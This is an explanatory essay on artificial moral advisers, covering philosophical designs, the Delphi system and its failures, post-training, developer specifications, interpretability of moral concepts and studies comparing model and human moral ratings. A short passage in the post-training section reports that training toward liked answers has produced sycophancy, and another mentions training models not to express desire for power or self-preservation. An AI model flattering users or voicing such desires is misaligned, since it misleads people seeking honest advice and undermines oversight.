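# Artificial moral advisers: how far recent AI research makes them a present possibility

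## What an artificial moral adviser is, and what it would have to do

An artificial moral adviser is a computer system that helps a person decide what they morally ought to do, but leaves the decision to them. The idea grew out of a philosophical debate about moral enhancement, the deliberate attempt to make people morally better. Some philosophers had proposed using drugs, hormones or genetic selection. Others replied that software could achieve the same goal with less interference in people's biology. Apart from a few prototypes and teaching programs, such advisers remained proposals through the 2010s. Then language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, began to answer moral questions in fluent prose, and philosophers who had treated the adviser as a future technology had to ask whether it already existed.

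A case from Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, gives an idea of the work involved. A committed environmentalist wants to keep their carbon footprint low. They are also devoted to their family, who live far away. They can afford to fly home and know what the flight would do to the footprint. Should they go? Suppose the traveller types this into an adviser in three or four sentences. To be of any use, the adviser has to do the following:

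1. Find the morally relevant features of the situation, meaning the facts that ought to bear on what the person should do. The emissions count, and so does a lonely parent. The airline's livery does not.
2. Ask for the facts that are missing. Is anyone at home ill? Is there a train? How long ago was the last visit?
3. Know, or infer, what this person values and how much. They may not have said, and they may be wrong about themselves.
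4. Give reasons that connect the facts to the values, so that the person can inspect them and disagree.
5. Suggest an answer, or a short list of defensible ones.

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, put a similar list into notation. The user supplies a description *q* of a quandary. From it the system derives a set of possible actions (fly, take the train, stay at home and phone) and the likely consequences of each. The system also starts with a list of abstract values, such as loyalty, and for each value *v* it works out a precept *p* that fits the case, written ψ(*q*, *v*) = *p*. For example, loyalty might require being at home in the month of a mother's operation. Finally, the system checks the consequences of each action against those precepts. Most of the difficulty is in computing ψ, which nobody can write out as a table because loyalty requires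 different conduct in every family. The scheme also takes *q* as given, so it leaves out the questions that a good adviser would ask before starting.

### Four designs

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed a "moral AI" that would watch for conditions that distort judgment, point out the user's biases and recommend a course of action. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes their description of how it would work. The user would give a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list, such as helping others, legality, family and environmental protection. For each decision, the program would rate how far each option upholds or compromises each value, on a scale from 1 (upholds) to −1 (compromises), and multiply each rating by that value's weight.

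Suppose the traveller gives family a weight of 1 and the environment 0.7, and the program rates flying at 1 for family and −0.8 for the environment. If it adds the weighted ratings, flying scores 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. A slow train and a shorter stay, rated 0.6 for family and 0.3 for the environment, score 0.6 + 0.21 = 0.81, so the program recommends the train. The arithmetic is easy, but supplying the ratings is harder because it requires noticing that there is a train, seeing that a shorter stay is worse for the family, and judging how much worse.

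Klincewicz had a different complaint, which was that an adviser that follows its user's values can leave the user's prejudices in place. He imagined John, who sees a police officer abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. John sincerely gives justice and benevolence full weight, but he does not think they cover Chinese people. Klincewicz therefore preferred a program that would argue with its user from moral theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism.

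In the best-known version of the idea, the adviser still serves the user. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with small everyday failures, such as wanting to recycle an empty cup but not knowing which bin leads to a recycling plant. Its model is the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can consider them all at once, has no stake in the matter, and is dispassionate, consistent and otherwise an average person. Firth used this figure to explain what moral statements mean. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted a working approximation, but made one large change by having it apply the user's own principles. Its "you ought to take the train" is short for "if these are your principles, you ought to take the train". Since few people can state their principles,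 the program would ask what they think right in various circumstances and work out rules from the answers. A user could also pick a ready-made version, such as one set up by Catholic experts. The program could return either a single recommendation or a ranking of options.

An adviser like this would serve a cruel person as efficiently as a kind one. To prevent this, Giubilini and Savulescu proposed "moral filters", limits on the principles the program will accept, which a panel of moral experts would help to set. The program might, for example, never advise killing or stealing. They accepted that it would then be no help in the rare cases where killing or stealing is right. Galatolo and colleagues object that whoever sets the limits takes a stand on right and wrong, which deferring to the user was supposed to make unnecessary. They add that within those limits the adviser risks becoming an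 echo chamber. Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial reply, which is that the advice can be unwelcome. A user who asks for strictly utilitarian advice may be told to give half their income to charity. They may then decide to give a third, which is still much more than they gave before, or realize that they are not a utilitarian.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, thought that this user still did too little. They rejected what they called exhaustive enhancement, where a machine decides and people obey (the definition above also rules that out). But they also objected to an adviser that deliberates on the user's behalf. The user need not understand how the program got from values to recommendation, so if it broke down they would decide no better than before. Nor would it push them to question the values they had entered. Lara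 and Deckers wanted a Socratic machine: the person proposes an answer, the machine questions it, and the person makes the final decision. It might ask the traveller where the emissions figure comes from, what "owing it to my family" means, and whether they would accept the same excuse from a neighbour. It would mention where their view departs from common opinion or from the debate among ethicists. It could also warn them that they had slept badly. Galatolo and colleagues find the idea attractive but underspecified, since Lara and Deckers do not say what patterns of reasoning the machine should follow. After the release of ChatGPT, a researcher told Nautilus, a science magazine, that nobody had yet developed the Socratic assistant commercially, though companies had approached Lara about it.

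The latest of the four designs comes from Giubilini, Savulescu and colleagues, who criticised earlier proposals, including their own, for treating a person's values as fixed. People often learn what they value by looking back at what they did, and their values change. The proposed system, iSAGE, would be a language model further trained on one person's writings, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires and conversations about dilemmas. When asked for advice, it would describe the kind of person who would have made the user's past choices, identify which values such a person puts first, and predict what they would do now. It would also report its confidence and its reasons. In one example, Alex cares about family but takes a demanding job and visits her parents less and less. With access to her calendar, iSAGE could point out the growing gaps between visits and ask whether she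 intends to become someone who puts her career first. Giubilini and colleagues offered the design only as theory and called its feasibility uncertain.

### Why they looked remote

iSAGE at least had a technology to build on. The older designs assumed a machine that could read an ordinary situation, and nobody had one. Giubilini and Savulescu pointed to an existing phone app that found restaurants with vegetarian food or humanely raised meat, but the moral work in such an app is over before anyone opens it. Somebody has already decided which restaurants qualify.

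Some researchers tried to write moral principles into code. Lara and Deckers list several prototypes: JEREMY, which applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism; W.D., which drew on the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties; a medical offshoot of W.D.; and SIROCCO, for engineering ethics. Such programs could weigh only what their designers had provided for. Lara and Deckers illustrate this limitation with the example of Geoff, who grew up eating mussels. On an island he finds animals that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species, and they speak to him as he is about to boil them. Geoff can reconsider, but a program whose designers had fixed the relevant features in advance would go on treating the animals as mussels. Lara and Deckers attribute this to a lack of emotional sensitivity, and wrote that they knew of no computer with any sensitivity to human moral interests.

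In another line of research, the Moral Machine project at MIT asked more than two million people what a driverless car should do in cases like the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. A system trained on their answers learns which of two parties to spare when those are the only options, but nothing about choices involving parents, flights and trains.

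In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that when he won funding in 2019 for a project on AI and moral skill, AI systems were so poor that even minimal moral competence seemed a hopeless aim. Until about mid-2022, he writes, it was "fanciful" to expect any AI system to show any "normative competence", his term for the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He counts coding Kant's categorical imperative and training on trolley judgments among the ludicrous proposals of the time. He has since built a research programme on the moral abilities of language models, which may bias him in favour of current systems. This is less of a concern for his low opinion of earlier systems, since he held it while he had a grant to study the subject.

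### What changed: language models and their training

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. In the first stage of training, a program has the network predict each next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text from what came before, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. To produce an answer, software picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Nobody enters moral principles at this stage. But people write many advice columns, confessions, court judgments and accounts of family quarrels, and a network predicts such text better if it captures which facts people treat as important. Lazar thinks the models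 clearly acquire some deep moral understanding this way, though he finds it puzzling because the same text contains a great deal of bad moral reasoning.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned on material about breast surgery, which patients could question before an operation. The model keeps its general knowledge, but its answers lean towards the special material. The examples can also be bare moral verdicts, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", which is roughly how researchers made a system called Delphi, or one person's letters and diaries, as iSAGE would require. In prompting, a user or company puts instructions or background before the question. This can also change the model's advice, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

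After the first stage of training, a model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may produce three more, because questions often come in lists. Post-training is the further training that turns this text predictor into an assistant. It commonly includes instruction-tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies, and Lazar dates the turn in machine ethics to its arrival. It also includes learning from ratings. People, or an AI system working from written principles, compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. When people do the rating, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many recent models have also been trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Post-training can also introduce faults. *Robustness of large language models in moral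 judgements* (2025) describes how training towards answers that people like has led to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user whatever the merits. This is a serious fault in an adviser. If the traveller writes "I've more or less booked the flight, that's all right, isn't it?", the advice should not depend on the last few words.

### The near-term argument

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, write that language models have "renewed hope" in moral enhancement. Lazar goes further and judges current systems probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human, though his main concern is with AI agents that must behave well, and advice comes into it only by the way. The argument that such remarks suggest has three premises and a conclusion:

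1. Helping a person with a moral decision takes certain capacities, namely those that the five tasks call for.
2. Current language models have these capacities.
3. The models are widely available.
4. So artificial moral advisers are a present possibility.

Someone could object to the opening premise that advice has to come from a being that can feel the force of what it recommends. Lara and Deckers held that moral judgment requires emotional sensitivity. Galatolo and colleagues reply that sound reasoning is sound wherever it came from, so an adviser need not be a moral agent. Landes and colleagues give the example of a biologist whose colleague teases her, as he always does, that she has botched the statistics in her new paper. She thinks it over and finds that this time she has, so she learns something true from a man who was only joking. The reply seems right when users can check the adviser's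 reasons for themselves, but it is less reassuring when they skip the reasons and accept the suggested answer.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that current models have the capacities. Lazar is confident only that they can recognise and understand reasons in one written case at a time. He thinks coherent judgment across many cases is still at the frontier of what models can do. He also observes that anyone who has reduced a real choice to fewer than 500 words has already done nearly all the work of picking out what matters, as the traveller did before typing anything. A test that gives the model a finished vignette, a short written case put to people or models for a moral judgment, also omits two of the five tasks, because there are no missing facts to ask for and no particular user whose values the model has to find out. The premise that capable models are available is easier to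 support, but Lazar tells sceptics to try the most capable models with reasoning switched on, and the model that someone gets free on a phone may not be one of those.

"Present possibility" is also vague. It may mean only that such systems exist, so that the traveller can ask a machine today and get something that deserves to be called advice. Evidence on this includes systems that researchers have built, such as the combination of several language models in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026), and records of what people ask chatbots. It may also mean that the systems advise as well as people do. Testing this requires a comparison, either by judges who do not know which advice came from a machine or by experts who score answers against set criteria, and the result will depend on whether the human adviser is a friend, a newspaper columnist or a professional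 ethicist. Experiments in which models predict human verdicts are weaker evidence here than they seem, because a machine could forecast exactly what most people would say about the flight and still have nothing useful to tell this traveller.

Or it may mean that people can rely on the advice, which a good average score does not show. A system shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers for whatever reason, and moral competence if it gives them because of the morally relevant considerations. Competence gives far better grounds for trusting the system in a case that nobody has tried before. Experimenters can look for it by altering the question. The advice should stay the same when only the wording changes, and change when a morally relevant fact does, for example if the mother falls ill. Studies of people who take the advice provide evidence of how relying on it affects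 them. Excellent results on all these tests would still not persuade some philosophers, because they think nobody should adopt a moral judgment simply on the word of an adviser, human or machine.

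## How machines were trained to make moral judgments

One way to find out whether a machine can give a moral verdict is to build one and let people try it. A single program that returns a sensible judgment on an ordinary sentence about lying to a friend shows that this is possible, which a sceptic could still doubt in 2019. It does not show how often the system is right on cases its builders did not pick, why it is right, or whether people who follow its advice make better decisions. Absurd verdicts count against the system that gives them, and perhaps against the method behind it, but not against every later machine.

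### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, did most to start the argument. People typed in an action, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and got back a short verdict, in this case "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described how they built it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and in a later revision counted more than four million queries from the public. They published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025.

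The plan came from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one might study ethics by presenting many cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgments. Rawls never carried this out, but Jiang and colleagues thought paid online workers and neural networks now made it feasible. They also hoped that training a network on examples would spare them from choosing moral principles themselves.

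Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. Most of them derive from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, which took about 104,000 everyday situations from two Reddit forums (including "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels), a set of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Online workers then wrote rules of thumb about the situations, each pairing an action with a judgment, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Three smaller datasets added stories with a moral and an immoral course of action, social media posts that workers had marked as offensive or not, and clear-cut cases chosen to exclude disputed subjects such as mercy killing.

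The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many judgments people made. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, and Jiang and colleagues derived about 1.45 million entries from them. They used templates to turn statements into questions and to attach actions to their circumstances. They flipped "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired the flipped version with the answer "no, it is kind". They also varied the grammar, so that "ate pizza" and "eating pizza" would be treated the same way. The workers who supplied the judgments were mostly white, educated Americans.

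Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. An earlier project had fine-tuned T5-11B on common-sense questions, which matters because moral judgments often depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin requires knowing something about electricity. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the resulting model on the Norm Bank for about three days. Each entry pairs a situation *s* with a judgment *j*, and the training adjusts the weights to raise *p*(*j* | *s*), the probability the model gives to that judgment when shown that situation.

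Users could enter an action, a question or a statement. For an action or a question, Delphi returned a label of positive, negative or "discretionary" (up to the person), along with a phrase such as "it's rude". For a statement, it agreed or disagreed. For example, it answered "we should not pay women and men equally" with "no, we should". Delphi did not give reasons or ask for missing facts, although a later companion system, ClarifyDelphi, generated clarifying questions. Of the five tasks in the traveller's case, Delphi attempted the last and, implicitly, part of the first.

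Jiang and colleagues tested it on Norm Bank cases that it had not seen, alongside OpenAI's general models:

| System | Preparation for the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi (2021) | fine-tuned on the Norm Bank | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | none | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 examples in the prompt | 75.2% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 30 examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | none | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | none | 79.5% |

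The gap between 92.8% and 60.2% looks enormous, but the two figures measure different things. Delphi's is the average of two ratings by online workers, who read its phrases and voted, three to a phrase, on whether they were plausible. The figure for GPT-3 without examples is an average accuracy on bare labels, and the researchers obtained each label by checking which one the model found most probable. On labels alone, with "positive" and "discretionary" merged, Delphi averages about 95.8% and GPT-3 rises from 60.2% to about 75.6% when it gets thirty examples. Thirty examples cannot teach anyone much morality. More likely they tell the model what sort of answer the test wants. Delphi's own accuracy on actions and questions drops to 80.4% when it has to tell "positive" from "discretionary" as well, though that line is blurry for people too. (Is eating an apple good, or merely fine?)

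A second test, closer to what an adviser needs, used 259 situations that Jiang and colleagues wrote by adding circumstances to a simple action. Ignoring a friend's phone call is "rude", but not if you have just had a fight. Mowing the lawn late at night is rude, unless you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got 88.7% of these situations right, against 75.4% for the better of two GPT-3 set-ups. Jiang and colleagues report that when an added circumstance shifted people's judgment, Delphi's always shifted in the same direction, but the size of the shift matched only 74.5% of the time. For 2021 this was a real advance on programs whose designers had to list the relevant features in advance, because Delphi took account of details such as the remoteness of the house without being given a rule about them.

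Delphi's failures were just as striking. It said that practising drums at 12:00 or 12:15 was "okay", but that at 12:30 it was "rude". It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but said that doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay". It judged that killing a bear was wrong, even a cute one, but erred when the bear was ugly. It also judged "performing genocide" wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi considered spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and only $15 billion wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* found that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

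Jiang and colleagues attribute the genocide verdict to pleasant phrases like "creates jobs", which usually accompany good actions and can sway the judgment. The same explanation makes the correct answers look less impressive. If "middle of nowhere" mostly appears in descriptions of acceptable actions, a network could judge the lawnmower case correctly without using the fact that there is nobody to wake.

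Other errors reflected the workers' own blind spots. The researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of them, most often when the people were poor, homeless or from countries such as North Korea. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the failures fell to 0.2%, so part of the problem was that Delphi treated the statements as descriptions of the world as it is. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India "normal", which many Indians would dispute.

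Jiang and colleagues tried to correct Delphi in two ways. They had workers correct its answers to about 78,000 queries from the website, many about race and gender, and then retrained it. This roughly halved the human-rights errors, to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid that combines Delphi with explicit rules drawn from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". For example, given "mass genocide for greater good", the hybrid collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, on paraphrases and on the parts, adds the verdicts of the rules, and searches for a large set of judgments that do not contradict one another. Delphi's verdict on the whole phrase counts three times as much as a rule. The majority within that set determines the answer, which in this case is negative. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on hard queries from the website and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. Unlike Delphi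 alone, it also lets users see which judgments produced the result.

### The dispute over crowd opinion

Within weeks of the launch, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) criticised the whole undertaking in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argued that even if the training goes perfectly, *p*(*j* | *s*) can only mimic the people who supplied the judgments, so the best possible Delphi would give users roughly the results of a poll of those people. A poll is a poor substitute for ethics because it averages views at one moment, whereas people form and revise their moral views by arguing, and often by dissenting from what most of their neighbours accept.

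Talat and colleagues rejected Jiang and colleagues' description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning one that reports what people believe without endorsing it. They argued that calling something wrong means saying how people ought to behave, so a machine that makes such judgments on request is prescribing conduct, whatever its makers intend. Delphi's makers were proud of the diversity of their data, but Talat and colleagues pointed out that diverse data contains conflicting moral views. Those conflicts belong in a description of a population's morals, but they would make a guide to conduct contradict itself.

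Critics also made more specific complaints. Delphi's answer that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad" was medical advice, and its answer about Mormons and coffee was a report of a religious rule. "Should I do my homework?" may be a question about the rules, about one's goals or about what one feels like doing, and only the first is plausibly an ethical question. Critics also objected that no one can hold Delphi accountable for a bad verdict.

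Jiang and colleagues replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people for their moral views since 1981 and publishes the most common answers. Nobody thinks that the survey's staff are deciding what is right and wrong. Going from "most people think this wrong" to "this is wrong" takes a further argument, which they said they had not given, and they did not endorse using Delphi to make decisions. They answered the objection about contradictions by saying that moral philosophy normally starts from conflicting intuitions. In Rawls's later work, the thinker can start with judgments and principles that conflict, and goes back and forth, revising principles to fit firm judgments about cases and giving up judgments that conflict with well-supported principles, until the two agree in what Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

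The second reply is right that the Norm Bank could be good raw material for such a process, but it applies less well to Delphi, which gives verdicts before anyone has done the revising. The survey comparison also seems weak, because a survey gives the share of a particular population that holds a view, while Delphi displayed "it's wrong" with no percentage or population. Carnegie Council recounts that the institute first billed Delphi as a "moral machine", added a disclaimer within days, and soon made visitors tick three boxes before they could ask anything. By 2025 Jiang and colleagues were writing that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to daily decisions, and they left it to theorists and society to debate whether a successor should ever give direct ethical advice.

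So Delphi is weaker evidence about moral advisers than its accuracy suggests. It does show that a network can learn from examples to predict a population's everyday moral verdicts, including verdicts on combinations of circumstances that nobody had written rules for.

### Why general models took over

General models up to GPT-4 still scored below Delphi on Delphi's own test. That test measures agreement with a particular group of workers, and Delphi was trained on about 1.4 million entries from the same source. But a two-word verdict doesn't help a traveller who wants to talk over a flight home, however well it matches the workers' judgments. General models displaced Delphi because they could take in a long, untidy account, give reasons, ask questions and continue the conversation when the person objected. Researchers still fine-tune models on human choices, as they did with Centaur, but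 mainly to predict behaviour.

One of the Delphi experiments hints that general models get much of their moral knowledge from predicting ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller version of T5 on only 0.1% of the training data, about 1,400 entries, and it reached 86.9% accuracy. The full dataset raised that to about 93%. A network cannot learn the whole of everyday morality from 1,400 short examples, so it probably knew much of what it needed already. Jiang and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from GPT-3's poor scores, writing that general models pick up only minimal knowledge of human morality by default. But that version of GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and such a model can know a good deal about rudeness and still be bad at answering test questions about it.

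Instruction-following closed much of that gap, since a model trained to follow instructions no longer needs thirty examples to give the kind of answer a person wants. It also let people draw on a model's moral knowledge in ways nobody had specifically trained for. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with questions that invite stereotyped or discriminatory answers. The models varied in size, and all had post-training on human ratings. They received either the question alone, the question with an instruction to avoid bias, or the question with that instruction and a prompt to reason about how to avoid bias before answering. The instruction began to work at about 22 billion weights, and it generally worked better in larger models and with more training on ratings.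 In a test about admitting students to a law course, it led the largest model to favour Black applicants rather than treat applicants equally. The larger models therefore had a notion of discrimination that they could apply when told to avoid bias, but following the instruction did not guarantee the right amount of correction.

Training also uses human ratings, which can favour a reply that notices the lonely parent over one that mentions only the emissions. Talat and colleagues' objection still applies, because the judgments of a paid group shape the result. It is now harder to tell which judgments those are, since a rater who prefers one answer may like its tone, length or conclusion. A later section discusses a bias in moral verdicts that researchers have traced to post-training.

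Developers can replace some of those raters with an AI model that picks whichever answer better fits a written principle, a method called Constitutional AI. People still decide the outcome by writing the principles. This is some improvement, because anyone can read and criticise the principles, whereas nobody recorded the raters' reasons.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, examined how detailed the principles should be. They compared lists aimed at particular faults, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with a single principle that amounts to "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned from the single principle to behave harmlessly and not to express interest in power, though the longer lists gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. The single principle does not specify what is good for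 humanity, so its success is further evidence that the models bring moral knowledge to the task. However, the study was about harmless behaviour, and a harmless model can still give the traveller useless advice.

The last ingredient is reasoning before answering. Delphi went straight from the query to a verdict. A person faced with genocide that creates jobs can weigh the jobs against the deaths and see that the comparison is grotesque. A model that writes out intermediate steps can do something similar, because it works out each step from the text of the earlier ones. In the traveller's case, it might list the options, notice that no one has mentioned a train, and only then compare them. The user can also check the written steps. However, they may not be what produced the answer, since a model may write a respectable argument for a conclusion it would have reached anyway.

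### What developers ask for on contested questions

Companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave, and these affect what an adviser will say when reasonable people disagree. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to treat moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open empirical ones. On hot-button issues such as abortion, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer an opinion. If asked directly, it may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

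The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec went further towards neutrality. On moral questions, the assistant should set out the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, which it should plainly call wrong. Where there are several significant views, it should weigh them partly by their public or cultural support, so popular opinion can influence its answers, somewhat as crowdworkers' judgments influenced Delphi's.

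Read strictly, the OpenAI rule would have ChatGPT lay out the considerations about the flight without recommending a choice. Some philosophers would welcome that, including Lara and Deckers, who wanted the machine to question people and leave the deliberation to them. Someone who wants a recommendation may find it evasive. The rule also makes test results harder to interpret, because a model that declines to choose between two options may be following its developer's policy, and a test that marks this as wrong then measures the policy. These documents state what the developers intend, and the models may not behave accordingly.

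### Looking inside the network

If general models absorb moral concepts from text, researchers should be able to find traces of those concepts inside them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, with between 7 and 70 billion weights. They studied two versions of each model, one from before instruction-tuning and one from after. They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

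While a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers fed the models vignettes about each foundation and recorded the point reached at the end of each vignette. To find a direction for care, they averaged the points for the care vignettes and subtracted the average for a contrasting set:

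*v* = mean(*h*, care vignettes) − mean(*h*, contrasting vignettes)

Here *h* is the recorded point, and the researchers scaled *v* to length one. For any new text, the product *v* · *h* gives a score for how far the network's state lies in the care direction. One could compute a direction like this for almost any two sets of text, so the researchers checked the method on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation. They scored the posts without giving the models the labels, and measured how far the scores for posts about care lay from the scores for the others. They also used breaches of mere social convention as a control.

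The directions separated the posts in line with the human labels. The structure was present in models that had only learned to predict text, and post-training altered parts of it. Yu and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second kind of network that breaks each internal state into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of those features were clearly linked to particular moral foundations. Finally, they added a multiple of a direction, *v*, to the network's internal state, *h*, while it was working, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, and the model's moral answers shifted predictably.

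The steering step matters most because it shows that changes along these directions change the answers. Finding the directions alone would have left open the possibility that the network doesn't use the information. The study therefore counts against the idea that models only string together moral-sounding phrases with nothing organised behind them.

Finding separate directions for moral concepts in a network gives only limited reason to trust its advice. Pushing the network along a direction shows that the direction can affect its answers, but when the model answers normally, the bear's ugliness may still sway it. A model can also represent a concept accurately and misuse it in a decision, much as a swindler understands trust well and exploits it. The traveller needs to know how much loyalty to a distant parent should count against the emissions from one flight, and a well-separated loyalty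 direction doesn't settle that. The researchers also suggest that the separation supports theories that divide morality into several independent parts over theories that reduce it to harm. That seems a stretch, since the models learned from what people write, and people may have five vocabularies for one underlying concern.

### An adviser made of several models

Delphi's makers borrowed the first half of Rawls's idea, collecting judgments. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, from September 2026, tries to automate the second half, reflective equilibrium. The paper raises the concern that chatbots give different verdicts, with different reasons, when someone asks again. To address this, it proposes a fixed 20-step procedure that starts with an intuitive judgment, searches for principles that conflict with it, and ends with a revised judgment that the system can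 justify.

The system, CREA, has six components, called agents. Four correspond to stages of the deliberation (cognitive, reflective, equilibration and evaluation), one coordinates the others, and one measures the quality of the result. Five different language models independently look for relevant principles, produce counterarguments and score the considerations for and against, so that one model's habits do not determine the answer. On the traveller's question, a first answer of "fly" would have to hold up against objections from models that had not proposed it. CREA can also retrieve material from a store of ethical principles and a bank of reasoning from earlier cases, which it gives to the models before they continue. The user can inspect a record of the whole process.

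The designers compared four versions to see what each addition contributes: a single agent, several agents, several agents running on different models, and the third version with the two stores added. They ran each version 500 times and scored the advice for consistency, justifiability, correct procedure and "normative alignment". The versions with several models scored higher than the simpler ones on justifiability and normative alignment.

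However, CREA's own group of models did the scoring, and no human ethicist took part. Language models that reward principles and counterarguments may well rate a system higher for producing more of them, even if its advice is no wiser. The designers acknowledge this, presenting the results as comparisons between versions of their own system and treating its usefulness to people as a hypothesis that still needs testing with users. CREA is still much stronger evidence than Delphi that a moral adviser can be built, because it is a running system that is meant to advise, gives its reasons and challenges its own first answer. The quality of its advice is still unknown, and judges from outside the system will be needed to assess it.

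## How well models predict the moral judgments of groups of people

CREA's designers left the scoring to language models. Comparing a model's answers with people's judgments of the same cases is a more independent check. Psychologists have collected ratings of good and bad deeds for decades, so researchers can give a model those cases and compare its answers with the average human ratings. Delphi's answers matched those of the kind of workers whose judgments it was trained on, so a similar match from a general model not trained for the purpose would be more surprising.

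In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies. The scenarios included good deeds as well as bad ones, and the bad ones ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. According to Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), the model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at *r* = .95, and the correlation held for people of different ages and genders. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and the finding matters now mainly because it encouraged the idea that models could stand in for human participants, at least in studies built around short written scenarios.

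### Correlation and agreement

A correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Let *x* be people's average rating of a case and *y* the model's rating, each measured from its own mean. Then

*r* = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² · Σ*y*²)

Suppose people rate four acts −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4. Here Σ*xy* is 20, Σ*x*² is 10 and Σ*y*² is 40, so *r* = 20/√400 = 1. The correlation is perfect, but the model's ratings differ from people's by 1.5 points on average. An adviser like this would exaggerate, telling someone who had snapped at a waiter that they had done something dreadful. A model that rated the acts −1, 0, 2 and 3 would also get a perfect correlation, but it would rate the second act as neutral when people thought it was wrong.

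A model's moral ratings can correlate closely with people's and still be more extreme. Schröder and colleagues had American participants rate 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had several models rate the same scenarios. The ratings of a mini version of GPT-4 correlated with people's averages at .99. But the published averages show that the model's rating was further from neutral than people's in all but one of the 30 scenarios, with a typical gap of about 0.9 of a point. For example, people gave an average rating of −1.96 to a man whipping his pony for breaking out of its pen, while the model gave −3.58. For copying a classmate's exam answers, the ratings were −2.24 and −3.80.

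The choice of cases also makes a high correlation easy to get. All 30 acts are plainly good or plainly bad, and none has a human average between −1.9 and 2.4. A program that could answer only +4 or −4, and always picked the right side, would also correlate with people's averages at about .99, although it would rate theft and murder the same. The full set of 464 scenarios is more varied, so the correlation of .95 may reflect somewhat more than an ability to sort good deeds from bad ones, but much of it still reflects that ability. Such sorting was already remarkable for a general program, but people mostly need advice about cases near the middle of the scale, like the flight home.

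### Centaur

GPT-3.5 got its result without special training in how people behave in experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) gave a model called Centaur that training, hoping that this single model could predict what people do in any psychology experiment described in words.

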